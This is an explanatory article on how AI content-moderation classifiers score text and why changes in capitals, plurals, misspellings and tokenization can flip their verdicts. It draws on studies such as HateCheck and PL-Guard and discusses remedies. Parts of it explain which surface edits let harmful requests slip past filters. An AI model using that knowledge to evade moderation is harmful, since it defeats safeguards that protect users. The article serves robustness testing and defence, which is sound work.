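# Sensitivity of AI safety classifiers to spelling, wording and language

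## How a safety classifier reaches a verdict, and when the verdict flips

A safety classifier is a program that labels text or images as allowed or not allowed under a policy. Companies that offer AI systems run classifiers on what people send and what the system produces, and block whatever the policy forbids. The policy applies to meaning, so a rule against advice on committing crimes holds however someone words the request. But the classifier works only from characters or pixels, and its decision sometimes changes when someone capitalizes a word, drops an "s" or translates a word into another language, even though the meaning stays the same.

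In an invented example, one person types "How do I kill a frozen process on my laptop?" and another types "how do i kill frozen proceses on my laptop". The second message has no capitals or question mark, and its noun is plural and misspelled. Both people want routine help with a computer, so any ordinary policy allows both messages. A filter that allows the first and blocks the second has reacted to how the message is written.

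### Where filters sit, and the main kinds

A prompt filter checks what the user sends, and an output filter checks what the AI system produces, usually before the user sees it. The two need separate judgments because a safe question can get an unsafe answer. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to buy a tiger in America and an AI system that suggests stealing one from a zoo. Products also differ in when they score an answer. When an application shows an answer as it is being written, OpenAI's moderation service returns its scores only after the whole answer is complete. *PGuard* (2026) describes a filter that can score the answer at every token, which is a unit of text, often a word or part of one, that a language model processes as one symbol.

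The simplest filter is a word list, which blocks any message containing a listed term. Word lists are still in use. Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?* describes a built-in list of profanities, and customers can add their own lists. A small text classifier learns from labeled examples which texts belong in a forbidden category. In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2023) describe one they built at OpenAI. They replaced the last layer of a lightweight language model with eight separate outputs, each of which scores one category.

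A guard model is a language model trained or instructed to act as a safety classifier. Llama Guard, an early one from Meta with seven billion parameters, reads a list of forbidden categories and the conversation, then writes "safe" or "unsafe". A probe is a far smaller classifier trained on a larger model's internal activations, the numbers that the larger model computes anyway as it reads, so the probe adds little computation. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that their probes matched language models at spotting requests for help with cyberattacks, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Other classifiers work on images, and the same service often handles both text and images. Microsoft's, for example, grades both for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm.

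### Scores and thresholds

Most filters decide whether to allow or block a text by computing a number, the score, and comparing it with a cut-off, the threshold. This decision is the verdict.

OpenAI's current moderation service works this way. It scores content from 0 to 1 in each of thirteen categories, including harassment, self-harm and violence, with higher scores meaning greater confidence that the content belongs in the category. It also returns a true-or-false field for each category and an overall field named "flagged". In OpenAI's sample output, a frame from a war film receives a violence score above 0.8. Six of the categories apply to images as well as text, and one request can return results for both the prompt and the answer. OpenAI advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy. It also warns that custom rules based on the scores may need recalibration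 because it keeps upgrading the underlying model. The same text can therefore receive a different verdict after an upgrade.

Google's *Safety and content filters* describes a filter that lets customers choose how high a rating must be before an answer is blocked. In one sample output, an answer scores 0.954 for dangerous content, so the filter rates it "high" and blocks it. The same answer scores between 0.11 and 0.23 for hate speech, harassment and sexual content, all of which count as "negligible". In another sample, a developer has told the model to be as mean as possible and asks for five disrespectful things to say to the universe after stubbing a toe. The answer scores 0.716 for harassment, which Google rates "medium", and the filter blocks it because the developer chose the strictest setting. The same answer would pass at the most lenient active setting, which blocks only "high" ratings.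 For Gemini 2.5 Flash and later models, this configurable filter is off unless the developer turns it on.

A score of this kind measures how likely content is to be unsafe, not how severe it is. Google's *Safety settings* compares "The robot punched me" with "The robot slashed me up". The first might have the higher probability of being unsafe, although a reader might find the second more severe. Google's newer filter can also use a severity score. Microsoft rates only severity, as safe, low, medium or high. Its documentation lists "You are the bomb!" as safe for violence, even though "bomb" is an alarming word.

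For a guard model, the score comes out of the way a language model writes. Before producing a token, the model assigns each candidate a raw number, called a logit. Wang and Li (2025), in *OpenGuardrails*, take the logits of just two candidates for the first token, "unsafe" and "safe". If these are u and s, then the score is

p = e^u / (e^u + e^s)

and the verdict is "unsafe" whenever p is at least as large as the threshold. Their system offers 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 as ready-made thresholds. The lowest of these raises recall, the share of harmful items that the filter catches. It also raises the false-positive rate, the share of harmless items that the filter blocks.

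Developers set a threshold by deciding which errors they are willing to accept. Kramár and colleagues searched for the threshold with the smallest weighted sum of error rates. They gave a weight of 50 to false positives on ordinary traffic, 5 to missed attacks, and 2 to false positives on harmless security questions that resemble attacks. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) instead set the threshold so that its probe would flag at most 5% of harmless validation records. At that threshold, the probe caught 93.1% of the harmful passages in records of AI agents at work. A single product may use many thresholds, as *PGuard* does for different categories, for prompts and answers, and for text with and without images. The small classifier in *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), which screens prompts in Bangla, refuses a prompt at an unsafe score of 0.43 or more, while a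 stricter profile refuses at 0.35, so a prompt that scores 0.40 is refused only under the stricter profile.

### Invariance and two flip rates

The surface form of content is how it is written or rendered, as distinct from what it means. A label-preserving change alters the surface form but not the correct verdict. A classifier is invariant to a kind of change, such as misspelling, if it gives the same verdict before and after every label-preserving change of that kind. This definition follows the invariance test in *Beyond Accuracy* (2020), which presents a method for testing language software. A tester alters an input in a way that should not affect the prediction, then checks that the prediction stays the same. The test only compares the program's predictions with one another, so a developer can run it on messages that nobody has labeled with correct answers.

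The edits do need to preserve the label, meaning that the correct verdict stays the same, but they can change the meaning slightly. In the laptop example, the plural changes the question from one process to several without changing the correct verdict. A bigger problem for research is mistaking an edit for label-preserving when it has made a harmful request innocent, because the classifier is then right to change its verdict. *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (2021), a survey, cites work on several standard techniques for altering text automatically, which found that a significant portion of the altered examples no longer had the original label or left human raters in strong disagreement about it.

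A verdict flips when it changes after an edit that leaves the correct label the same. Markov and colleagues give an example from sentiment analysis, in which a classifier might judge "a short and moving film" and "a short and moving movie" differently. This would mean that its prediction depends on the noun rather than the words of praise.

Researchers count flips in two ways, and the difference matters when comparing studies. The pair flip rate is the share of original and variant pairs whose verdicts differ. The set flip rate is the share of originals for which at least one of several variants flips the verdict. *ToolRosetta* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) reports pair flip rates for AI agents' actions rewritten in other formats. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) reports a set flip rate, which it calls the "label flip rate", for reworded answers from AI systems.

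Suppose a tester writes ten variants of each of 100 messages and finds 50 flips among the 1,000 pairs, a pair flip rate of 5%. The set flip rate is 5% if all 50 flips fall on the same five messages, and 50% if each flip falls on a different message. In general, with n variants per original, the set flip rate lies between the pair flip rate and n times the pair flip rate. If each variant had an independent 5% chance of flipping, the set flip rate would be 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%.

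Adding variants can raise the set flip rate but never lower it, because an original counts as flipped if any of its variants changes the verdict. A classifier with a set flip rate of 40% from ten variants may therefore be steadier than one with 20% from two, and the rate means little unless the study also gives the number of variants. The pair flip rate applies to someone who writes a message once and sends it, while the set flip rate applies to someone who keeps rephrasing after a refusal, whether out of frustration or to get past the filter.

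### The flip condition

A verdict flips when a change in spelling, wording or language moves the score across the threshold. If the score moves away from the threshold, or moves towards it without crossing it, the verdict stays the same, however large the move.

Changes in a score are easiest to measure in log-odds. The log-odds of a score p is ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 at p = 0.5, positive above it and negative below. For the guard model score given earlier, this simplifies to u − s, the difference between the two logits, so the model is already working in log-odds before it converts the result into a probability. A given change in log-odds moves the probability less near 0 or 1 than near 0.5. Going from 0.50 to 0.60 takes about 0.4 units of log-odds, and going from 0.60 to 0.98 takes about 3.5 more.

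In what follows, d is the log-odds of the original's score minus the log-odds of the threshold, and Δ is the shift in the score's log-odds caused by the new surface form. The classifier blocks the original if d ≥ 0 and the variant if d + Δ ≥ 0. A blocked item therefore flips to allowed exactly when Δ < −d, and an allowed item flips to blocked exactly when Δ ≥ −d.

Suppose, for illustration, that harmless edits shift the log-odds by random amounts drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.8. The threshold is a score of 0.5, which corresponds to log-odds of 0. A message with a score of 0.60 has log-odds of 0.41, about half a standard deviation above the threshold, so a single edit moves it below the threshold about 31% of the time. A message with a score of 0.98 has log-odds of 3.89, nearly five standard deviations above the threshold, so a single edit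 moves it below less than once in a million times. The last column below assumes ten variants with independent shifts.

| Score of the original | Log-odds | Chance that one variant flips | Chance that at least one of ten flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 31% | 97% |
| 0.75 | 1.10 | 8% | 59% |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.3% | 3% |
| 0.98 | 3.89 | under 0.0001% | under 0.001% |

For the message at 0.60, the chance that at least one of ten independent variants flips the verdict is 1 − 0.694^10, or about 97%. Real variants are seldom independent. Ten misspellings of the same word may all push the score the same way, which would make the true chance lower. Still, a tester who tries enough variants of a borderline message should expect a flip, even from a classifier with no particular weakness.

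Which messages are borderline depends on the threshold. With a threshold of 0.7, the message that scored 0.60 is allowed, and its score is 0.44 log-odds units below the threshold. Lowering the threshold to catch more harmful content changes which messages are close to it, and therefore which ones flip easily.

Borderline verdicts like these can flip even when scores barely change. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) reports an experiment that reworded the policy given to language models acting as safety judges but kept the judged items the same. The ranking of items by safety score stayed much the same, with rank correlations between 0.86 and 0.94 (1 would mean an identical order), but 2.9% to 7.4% of the items switched between pass and fail.

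A flip from a confident score is better evidence of a problem. With the invented noise above, a tester would need more than a million variants to expect one flip from 0.98. If such flips turn up among a few hundred variants, as they did for Pinneri and Louizos, small random shifts cannot explain them. More likely, the edit removed or added something the classifier weights heavily.

This inference is weaker than it looks if the model is overconfident, as it may be. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) examined nine guard models in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* and found that they tended to be overconfident. On a test set of prompts, several models made most of their predictions with 90% to 100% confidence. Of the six models tested on prompts, even the best had an average gap of 14.4 percentage points between its confidence and its accuracy. A score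 of 0.98 may be ordinary for a model that gives nearly everything an extreme score.

A common correction for overconfidence divides every log-odds value by a constant. Dividing by 5 turns a score of 0.98 into 0.69, which looks much less certain. As Pinneri and Louizos note, this correction changes no verdict at a threshold of 0.5. The same variants flip as before, because the distance to the threshold and the shifts between variants both shrink by a factor of five. Whether a flip is surprising therefore depends on the ratio of that distance to the classifier's own noise. Experimenters can estimate the noise with a placebo change, a trivial edit such as adding a trailing space.

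Some developers treat borderline scores separately. Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds on their probe. The system allows messages that score below the lower threshold, flags those that score above the upper one, and passes the rest, about 8% of cases at one setting, to a larger language model. The combination made fewer errors than either classifier alone. It gives a further check to the messages whose verdicts are most likely to flip from noise, but it doesn't protect against an edit that moves a score all the way across the middle band.

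### What a flip costs, and how it differs from an error

When a harmful request flips from blocked to allowed, the filter's recall falls. When a harmless request flips from allowed to blocked, the false-positive rate rises and someone loses a legitimate answer, often with no explanation. False blocks are easy to underrate because each one does little harm, but harmless messages vastly outnumber harmful ones. Among the user prompts that Markov and colleagues sampled, 0.04% involved self-harm, or about 400 in a million. Suppose a spelling habit lowered a self-harm filter's recall from 90% to 80% and raised its false-positive rate from 1% to 2%. In a million prompts written that way, the filter would miss 40 more harmful prompts and block about 10,000 more harmless ones. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026), a study of probes, notes more generally that at a fixed rate of false blocking, more harmless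 traffic means more false blocks. Kramár and colleagues give ordinary traffic heavy weight out of the same concern.

A harmful prompt that gets past a prompt filter does not necessarily cause harm, because the AI model may refuse it or an output filter may catch the answer. *The Entanglement Wall* makes this distinction in its own test of surface form, where a request could cross the probe's threshold, flipping the probe's verdict, while the underlying model still made the correct choice in a paired comparison.

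A flip can also correct an error, as when a classifier wrongly allows the original but blocks a variant. New errors and corrections can cancel out, so a test that reports only overall accuracy can miss the changed verdicts. Demirkiran and Ernstberger saw this with Llama 4 Maverick, a general-purpose language model that they used as a guard model. Writing the same action in a different format changed 2.6 to 3.6 percentage points more of the model's verdicts than a placebo change did, with no net change in its error rates.

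A classifier can also be consistent but wrong. In the same study, the researchers adapted Safiron, a guard model built to judge plans, to judge single actions. It caught only 10% of the harmful actions in one test collection, yet adding a trailing space flipped only 0.1% of its verdicts. A program that allowed every action would never change its verdict, but its recall would be zero. Training a classifier to be consistent can run into this problem. One method that Pinneri and Louizos tried reduced flips by pushing all scores towards "safe", and accuracy fell. A low flip rate is therefore a good sign only if the classifier's recall and false-positive rate on the same items are also acceptable.

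## Capital letters, plurals and misspellings

A word-list filter compares characters, so one wrong letter can prevent a match. Guard models and most small text classifiers first split the message into tokens, and a new spelling may change the split. Whether the verdict then changes depends largely on how well the model has learned that the old and new tokens mean the same thing.

### Word lists

The simplest word-list filter compares each word of a message with each entry, character by character. The entry "virus" misses "Virus" and "viruses", because computers store capital and small letters as different characters and the plural has two extra letters. Developers add rules to catch more forms, but each rule also catches some harmless words.

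The simplest rule is case folding, which converts the message and the list to lower case before comparing them. It matches every pattern of capitals, but it also merges the few words that differ only in capitals, such as the disease "AIDS" and the "aids" in "hearing aids". Another rule matches an entry anywhere inside a word, so "virus" matches "viruses" but also "antivirus", and "kill" matches "skillet".

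Stemming cuts off grammatical endings so that different forms of a word share one stem. The Porter stemmer, a widely used set of rules for English, reduces "poisoned" and "poisoning" to "poison". It gives "knife" and "knives" different stems, so a blocklist entry for one doesn't match the other. It also reduces both "arsenic" and "arsenal" to "arsen", so a blocklist containing "arsenic" would also block questions about Arsenal, the London football club.

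Regular expressions are patterns that describe sets of strings. The pattern "colou?r" matches both "color" and "colour", because the question mark makes the letter before it optional. Such a pattern catches only the variants its writer thought of. To catch other typing errors, a program can match any word that differs from a listed word by one edit, meaning one letter added, dropped, replaced or swapped with its neighbor. This works acceptably for long words but badly for short ones, since a single edit turns "bomb" into "comb", "tomb" or "womb".

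Listing every misspelling is impractical. A typist can drop a letter from "placenta" in 8 ways, swap two neighboring letters in 7, replace a letter in 200 and add one in 226, counting only distinct results. A single slip can therefore produce 441 misspellings of this one word, and two slips can produce many thousands more.

Image generators have relied on such lists. The Intercept (2023) reported that Midjourney rejected a prompt from Julia Rockwell, a data analyst who wanted a fun picture of a placenta for a friend who studies the organ. Midjourney told another user that the word "abortion" was banned, which suggests that it matched the word itself. PetaPixel's *Midjourney Bans Words About the Reproductive System to Fight AI Porn* (2023) lists more banned terms, including a singular ("placenta"), plurals ("fallopian tubes", "mammary glands") and an adjective ("uterine"), so the people who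 maintain such a list have to decide which forms of each word to enter. Midjourney's founder, David Holz, said the ban was temporary while the company improved its AI, and its moderators changed the banned words from time to time.

At least one company, Microsoft, has blocked a misspelled prompt. In March 2024, CNBC reported on disturbing pictures from its image generator, Copilot Designer. Within days, according to a follow-up that Newsio (2024) republished, the tool was blocking the prompts "pro choice", "four twenty" and "pro choce", all of which had appeared in CNBC's report. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Scrambles To Block Copilot From Creating Nightmarish Images* also mentions the misspelled phrase. A trained classifier might have blocked both spellings too, but the match with CNBC's report, including the typing error, suggests that someone copied the phrases into a list. If so, the list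 covered only one of hundreds of possible misspellings. It also blocked the ordinary names of political positions, regardless of the picture the user wanted.

Word lists have other problems besides spelling variants. Wang, Yurechko and colleagues (2024), in *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*, asked 37 people with no programming experience to build filters for YouTube comments. Each participant labeled 100 comments as keep or remove, then spent 15 minutes with each of three tools. One tool used keyword rules, with an option to match repeated letters, lookalike characters and other forms of a noun or verb. Another passed the participant's written instructions to the language model GPT-4, and a third trained a small classifier on examples the participant labeled.

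Recall was 23 percentage points higher with the written instructions than with the keyword rules. There was no significant difference in precision, the share of removed comments that the participant did want removed. Some participants forgot to include spelling variants, and others left out words that also had innocent uses. One complained that he would have to list a thousand words to cover what the language model could infer from ten. Because the rule tool could match many variants automatically, much of the gap in recall probably came from unwanted comments that contained none of the listed words in any form.

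### From letters to tokens

Most language models use subword tokenization, which keeps common words whole and splits rare ones into pieces. The program that does the splitting, the tokenizer, builds its vocabulary from a large collection of text. In byte-pair encoding, a common method, it starts with single characters and repeatedly joins the most frequent pair of neighboring pieces into a new piece until the vocabulary reaches a set size. A common word such as "virus" soon becomes one piece. "VIRUS" is much rarer, so the process may stop before joining all five letters.

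Suppose a very small vocabulary contains "virus" (number 11), "Virus" (12), "VIR" (13), "US" (14), "vir" (15), "es" (16), "su" (17) and each individual letter. To keep the example simple, the tokenizer takes the longest entry that matches the start of the word, then repeats this with the rest.

| Written form | Tokens | What the classifier receives |
|---|---|---|
| virus | virus | 11 |
| Virus | Virus | 12 |
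| VIRUS | VIR + US | 13, 14 |
| viruses | virus + es | 11, 16 |
| virsu | vir + su | 15, 17 |
| vrius | v + r + i + u + s | five numbers, one for each letter |

The classifier receives only the numbers. Nothing about 11 and 12 indicates that they stand for the same word, and the pair 13, 14 shares no number with either. For each number, the model looks up an embedding, a long row of values that represents the token in all later computation. These rows start out random, and training makes the rows for "virus" and "Virus" similar only because the two tokens appear in similar contexts and require similar predictions. The position of an error also matters, because in this vocabulary an error near the end of the word splits it into two tokens, while one near the start splits it into five single letters.

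*Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) notes that randomly changing the case of letters in a sentence can easily produce a completely different set of tokens. *Attention is Case-Sensitive* (2026) compared several families of tokenizers and found that all of them split words differently depending on capitalization. They often broke words written in all capitals or alternating case into many pieces. Mistral's tokenizer often split capitalized words almost into single characters.

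Splitting a word into different tokens can flip a classifier's verdict. Suppose a simple classifier adds up one weight per token to get the log-odds that a message is unsafe, and blocks the message if the total is at least 0. In a request for help with writing a computer virus, the token "virus" contributes 2.5 and the other tokens together contribute −1.0. The total is 1.5, a probability of 0.82, so the classifier blocks the request. If the word is in capitals and splits into "VIR" and "US", with weights of 0.3 and 0, the total is −0.7, a probability of 0.33, and the classifier allows the request.

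The plural "viruses" is less risky here because it keeps the token "virus" and its weight, and adds only the small weight of "es". Regular English plurals often split this way, though a real tokenizer may store a common plural as a separate token. An irregular plural such as "knives" doesn't contain the singular, so it can't keep the singular's token.

Models learn rare forms worst because training adjusts a token's embedding mainly when that token appears. If a training set contains "virus" a thousand times and "VIRUS" three times, the embedding for "VIRUS" gets few updates and stays near its random starting value. *The Text Classification Pipeline* (2025), a survey, gives the example of a single "houSe" in a dataset. A classifier that learns its embeddings from scratch may treat it as a new word, unrelated to "house".

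Guard models have an advantage because they start from a language model already trained on a very large amount of text, including headlines and angry posts in capitals. The later safety training uses much less text and may link only the common form of a word to the verdict "unsafe". The more similarly the language model already represents the common and rare forms, the more that link extends to the rare one.

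An uncased model converts all text to lower case before tokenizing it, so capitals can't change its verdict. A cased model keeps the capitals and has to learn which differences don't matter. BERT, a small language model from 2018 on which developers have built many classifiers, comes in both versions. Chat models are normally cased because they have to write capitals, and guard models built on them use the same tokenizer.

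*On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025) shows that ignoring capital letters does not protect a model from other small changes. The paper tested CLIP models, which match text with pictures, by searching for images with altered versions of the same query. Most of the models ignored capitals internally, so queries in upper and lower case returned identical rankings. But swapped characters and keyboard errors changed the results, and a single period at the end of a query could also change them. The experiments covered image search, so they provide no flip rate for any safety filter.

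### How a language model rebuilds a split word

Language models can rebuild many split words. Without this ability, guard models would fail on most messages in capitals. Two papers from 2026 show roughly how the rebuilding works.

*Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) gave models text split into single characters, although they had been trained on subword tokens. The models still performed well. The researchers found that the models internally reconstructed representations of whole words from the characters, and that later reasoning depended on these representations. The reconstruction relied on attention, the mechanism a model uses to combine information from different tokens. In the early layers, attention connected characters from the same group.

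*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) describes this process as two steps early in the computation, based on twelve models from eight families. First, attention carries a signal from the earlier pieces of the word to the last one, and the signal depends on which pieces they are. Then a second component, which processes each position separately, combines the signal with the embedding of the last piece. In longer words, the middle positions pass the information along in sequence. With the invented vocabulary above, a signal from "VIR" would reach the position of "US", and the model would combine it with the embedding of "US" to form something close to its usual representation of "virus".

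This is encouraging for safety classifiers but indirect, because both papers studied general language models and words that the tokenizer splits in an unusual way. A misspelling has wrong letters as well as an unusual split, so the model has more to correct. The second paper measured success by comparing the rebuilt word with the model's representation of the same word as a single token. Rare words, technical terms and names often have no single-token form, so this comparison often can't be made for the technical terms that a filter for dangerous chemistry, for example, needs to recognize.

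Splitting words into more tokens doesn't fully explain the effect of capitals. *Attention is Case-Sensitive* found that alternating capitals harmed performance even across models whose tokenizers split the same text into very different numbers of tokens. If the number of tokens were the main cause, models with fewer tokens should have suffered much less. Capitals may also affect models by carrying information. *perturber* (2026), which presents a tool for altering text in controlled ways, notes that a model can interpret capitals as emphasis or shouting. A harassment classifier may therefore give a message in capitals a higher score even if it recognizes every word. Whether that is a mistake depends on the policy, since some shouted messages are more threatening.

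### HateCheck: an early test of misspellings

In *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) published an unusually detailed test of how misspellings affect hate speech classifiers. They derived 29 tests from earlier research and from interviews with 21 employees of 16 British, German and American organizations whose work concerns online hate. Each test covers one thing a classifier should handle, such as threats, slurs, negation or altered spelling. Eighteen of the tests contain only hateful sentences, and the other 11 contain harmless sentences that resemble hateful ones, such as one that quotes hate speech to condemn it.

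The researchers wrote templates and filled the gaps with the names of seven groups, so that each group would appear equally often. Five annotators judged every sentence. The researchers dropped 22 sentences on which fewer than four annotators agreed with the intended label, along with all others from the same templates, which left 3,728 sentences.

Five of the tests concern spelling: swapped neighboring letters, missing letters, missing spaces between words, extra spaces inside words, and "leet speak", which replaces letters with similar-looking digits. The researchers tested two BERT models that they had trained on different collections of tweets, and two commercial products: Perspective, from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, and SiftNinja, from Two Hat. Because every sentence in the spelling tests is hateful, the percentages below are recall. The last two rows combine the published scores, weighted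 by the number of sentences in each test.

| Test | BERT, 24,783 tweets | BERT, 99,996 tweets | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped letters | 69.9% | 58.6% | 88.7% | 11.3% |
| Missing letters | 59.3% | 47.9% | 74.3% | 0.0% |
| Missing spaces between words | 68.1% | 51.1% | 80.1% | 13.5% |
| Extra spaces inside words | 43.9% | 37.6% | 74.0% | 22.5% |
| Leet speak | 48.0% | 43.9% | 68.2% | 16.2% |
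| All five spelling tests | 56.7% | 47.1% | 76.4% | 13.3% |
| The 13 other tests of hateful text | 83.5% | 73.3% | 95.1% | 7.2% |

Perspective and the two BERT models caught misspelled hate 19 to 27 percentage points less often than other hate. For every classifier, a missing letter lowered detection more than a swap did. Extra spaces were the hardest change for both BERT models, probably because the tokenizer can't join letters across a space. SiftNinja missed so much hate of every kind that its seemingly better results on misspelled text are weak evidence about the effect of spelling.

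The researchers scored groups of sentences and didn't compare each sentence with its own misspelled copy, so these figures aren't flip rates, and some of the gap may come from differences between the sentences. The five spelling tests also contain no harmless text, so a classifier that blocked every message with a typing error would score 100% on all of them. The tests therefore can't show whether harmless users who misspell words get blocked more often.

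HateCheck gives no separate result for capitals or plurals either. Both BERT models were uncased, so capitals could not have affected them. The researchers tested Perspective in December 2020 and SiftNinja in January 2021, so the table is best read as a record of what classifiers of that generation tended to get wrong.

### Typing errors and newer filters

More recent studies have tested guard models on noisy text, but they usually mix several kinds of error and report the change in F1. F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, and it reaches 1 only if a classifier makes no mistakes. Some studies report macro F1, the average of the F1 values for harmful and harmless text.

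*PL-Guard* (Krasnodębska, Seweryn et al., 2025) tested classifiers on 900 Polish texts, mostly answers from AI systems. There were 50 texts for each of 14 categories of harm and 200 harmless ones. The researchers also made a noisy copy of each text with 1 to 20 random edits. These included typing errors, missing or altered accents, mistakes typical of scanned documents, and letters that a program had added, deleted, replaced or swapped. The table gives macro F1 for classifying texts as safe or unsafe.

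| Classifier | Original text | Noisy text | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| HerBERT, smallest training set | 0.927 | 0.913 | −0.014 |
| HerBERT, largest training set | 0.935 | 0.879 | −0.056 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 0.924 | 0.882 | −0.042 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.826 | 0.792 | −0.034 |
| Llama Guard 3, as released | 0.840 | 0.753 | −0.087 |
| Llama Guard 3, largest training set | 0.938 | 0.814 | −0.124 |
| WildGuard | 0.766 | 0.675 | −0.091 |
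| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.810 | 0.741 | −0.069 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.812 | 0.559 | −0.253 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.690 | 0.703 | +0.013 |

Among the accurate classifiers, HerBERT, a Polish relative of BERT, lost the least performance on noisy text, even though it is far smaller than the guard models and the researchers used its cased version, which distinguishes capital from lowercase letters. When trained on the same large collection, Llama Guard 3 did slightly better than HerBERT on the original texts but much worse on noisy ones, so a developer who tested only on clean text might have chosen the less reliable filter.

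Krasnodębska and colleagues credit small models trained on good data in the native language. That can't be the whole explanation, because they also trained an eight-billion-parameter model that its developers had adapted to Polish, and noise lowered its F1 by between 0.094 and 0.181. Greater size didn't protect GPT-4.1 either, and its score fell far more than those of the smaller models in its family. When its instructions included definitions of the harms, GPT-4.1 scored only 0.506 on noisy text, while a classifier that called every text unsafe would score 0.438. It isn't clear from F1 whether GPT-4.1 was allowing more harmful texts or blocking more harmless ones.

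Texts received about ten edits on average, regardless of length, so a short answer could become hard even for a person to read. The results therefore apply better to garbled text than to a message with one or two typos.

*LionGuard 2* (2025), which presents a filter for Singapore, reports a similar test on Singlish, the local variety of English. The researchers made five noisy copies of each text by randomly changing capitals, punctuation and spelling. On a scale from 0 to 100, F1 fell from 87.1 to 85.6 for their filter and from 64.0 to 52.2 for OpenAI's moderation service, but rose from 58.4 to 64.2 for the first LionGuard. Noise can raise F1 if it leads a classifier to flag harmful texts that it previously missed. As with overall accuracy, all three changes in F1 may hide flips that cancel out.

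Misspellings explain few of the mistakes that commercial moderation services make on existing datasets of online comments. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent about five million queries to five services from Google, its subsidiary Jigsaw, Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI. They examined missed hate speech by hand and found that spelling variation accounted for 0 to 3% of the misses. Hateful text that avoided slurs and other explicit words was a larger problem.

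This fits with the large losses in the noise tests, which put errors into every text. Suppose that 5% of harmful messages contain serious misspellings, and that recall is 90% on well-spelled messages and 70% on these. Overall recall is then 89%, only one point lower than without the misspellings. This average hides the effect on people who write that way all the time. It is also a poor guide to how well a filter handles deliberate misspellings, which *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025), a survey, describes as a particular concern for content moderation. If a filter is weak against some kind of misspelling, people trying to get past it have a reason to use that kind more often.

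None of these studies measured capitals or plurals separately. *LionGuard 2* mixes capitals with other noise, *PL-Guard* has no noise category for either, and HateCheck tests neither. These results therefore can't support a claim that a current guard model changes its verdict on, say, 2% of messages when their capitals change, or that plurals change fewer verdicts than typing errors do.

The nearest evidence on capitals comes from other tasks. *Oldies but Goldies* (2025) compared several simple classifiers on Romanian texts in their original form and in lower case. The largest difference in average accuracy across classes was 3.1 percentage points, and most were below 2. Capitals therefore carried little useful information for that task. But the training and test texts were always prepared in the same way, so the study didn't test how a classifier trained on ordinary text handles a message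 in capitals.

The missing measurement would be easy to make. The tool in *perturber* has separate settings for capitalizing a whole text, capitalizing the start of each word and changing random letters, plus one that returns the text unchanged for comparison. A developer could run each setting over a few thousand labeled messages and count how often the classifier's decision changes. Plurals are harder to test because changing a noun often means changing its verb or article too, and a careless edit would introduce a grammatical error along with the change being tested.

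### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to normalize text, which means converting different spellings to one standard form before the text reaches the classifier. Lowercasing is the simplest example, and a spelling corrector goes further. Unlike training, normalization guarantees that two messages get the same result if they become identical once normalized, unless the classifier has some randomness of its own.

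Normalization also erases real distinctions. *The Text Classification Pipeline* gives the example "Your band sounds like Rolling Stones". In lower case, a program may no longer be able to tell the rock band from stones rolling down a hill, and the compliment may look like an insult. Lowercasing can still be worthwhile, and the same survey cites work in which it improved classification. A spelling corrector is riskier because it guesses the intended word. It may replace a surname or a slang term with a common word that looks similar, and if the replaced word was the harmful one, the correction causes the classifier to miss it.

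A developer can limit this damage by scoring both the original and the normalized copy and blocking the message if either score crosses the threshold. Recall is then at least as high as with the original alone, but false positives can increase. If the filter wrongly blocks 1% of harmless messages in each form, the combined rate is between 1% and 2%, depending on how much the mistakes overlap. This method also loses the guarantee that normalization provides, because the original's score still depends on how the user typed the message.

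Developers can also copy labeled messages, randomly change the capitals, endings or spelling, and train the classifier on the copies with their original labels. The classifier then sees "VIRUS" and "virsu" with the same label as "virus", so training corrects the embeddings and weights that ordinary text leaves almost untouched. Röttger and colleagues suggest adding training cases like those a classifier gets wrong, but warn that the extra data might introduce new biases. Developers must also make these changes to harmless messages, because if only the harmful ones are misspelled, the classifier may learn to treat misspelling as a sign of harm.

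Adding more ordinary training data is not a substitute for training on noise. When Krasnodębska and colleagues increased HerBERT's training set from 6,487 texts to about 150,000, its F1 rose by 0.008 on clean text but fell by 0.034 on noisy text. With the same additions, Llama Guard 3 improved on both, but the gap between clean and noisy text grew from 0.107 to 0.124. Training on noise is limited to the kinds of error that the developer thought to simulate. Each noisy copy of a text also adds to the computation needed for training, and very heavy noise can make a message unreadable, in which case its original label is no longer correct.

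A third approach is to build the classifier on smaller units, such as characters or bytes, the units in which computers store text. A typing error then changes only one or two symbols in a sequence. Simple classifiers can get a similar benefit by counting character n-grams, which are runs of n neighboring characters. With n = 3, "virus" consists of "vir", "iru" and "rus", and "viruses" contains all three. The misspelling "virsu" shares only "vir" with "virus". Capital and lowercase letters are different characters, so "VIRUS" shares no n-grams with "virus", and a character-level model needs either lowercasing or training to handle capitals.

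Smaller units make sequences longer. A message of 100 tokens might contain 400 characters, and because standard attention compares every position with every other, processing it as characters would require 16 times as many comparisons. The model also has to learn from scratch how letters form words, which a subword vocabulary partly supplies. Google accepted these drawbacks for Perspective, whose character-level models Lees and colleagues described in a 2022 paper that Pinneri and Louizos cite. Perspective's lead over the BERT models on HateCheck's spelling tests was measured before that paper was published, so it isn't evidence for the newer design.

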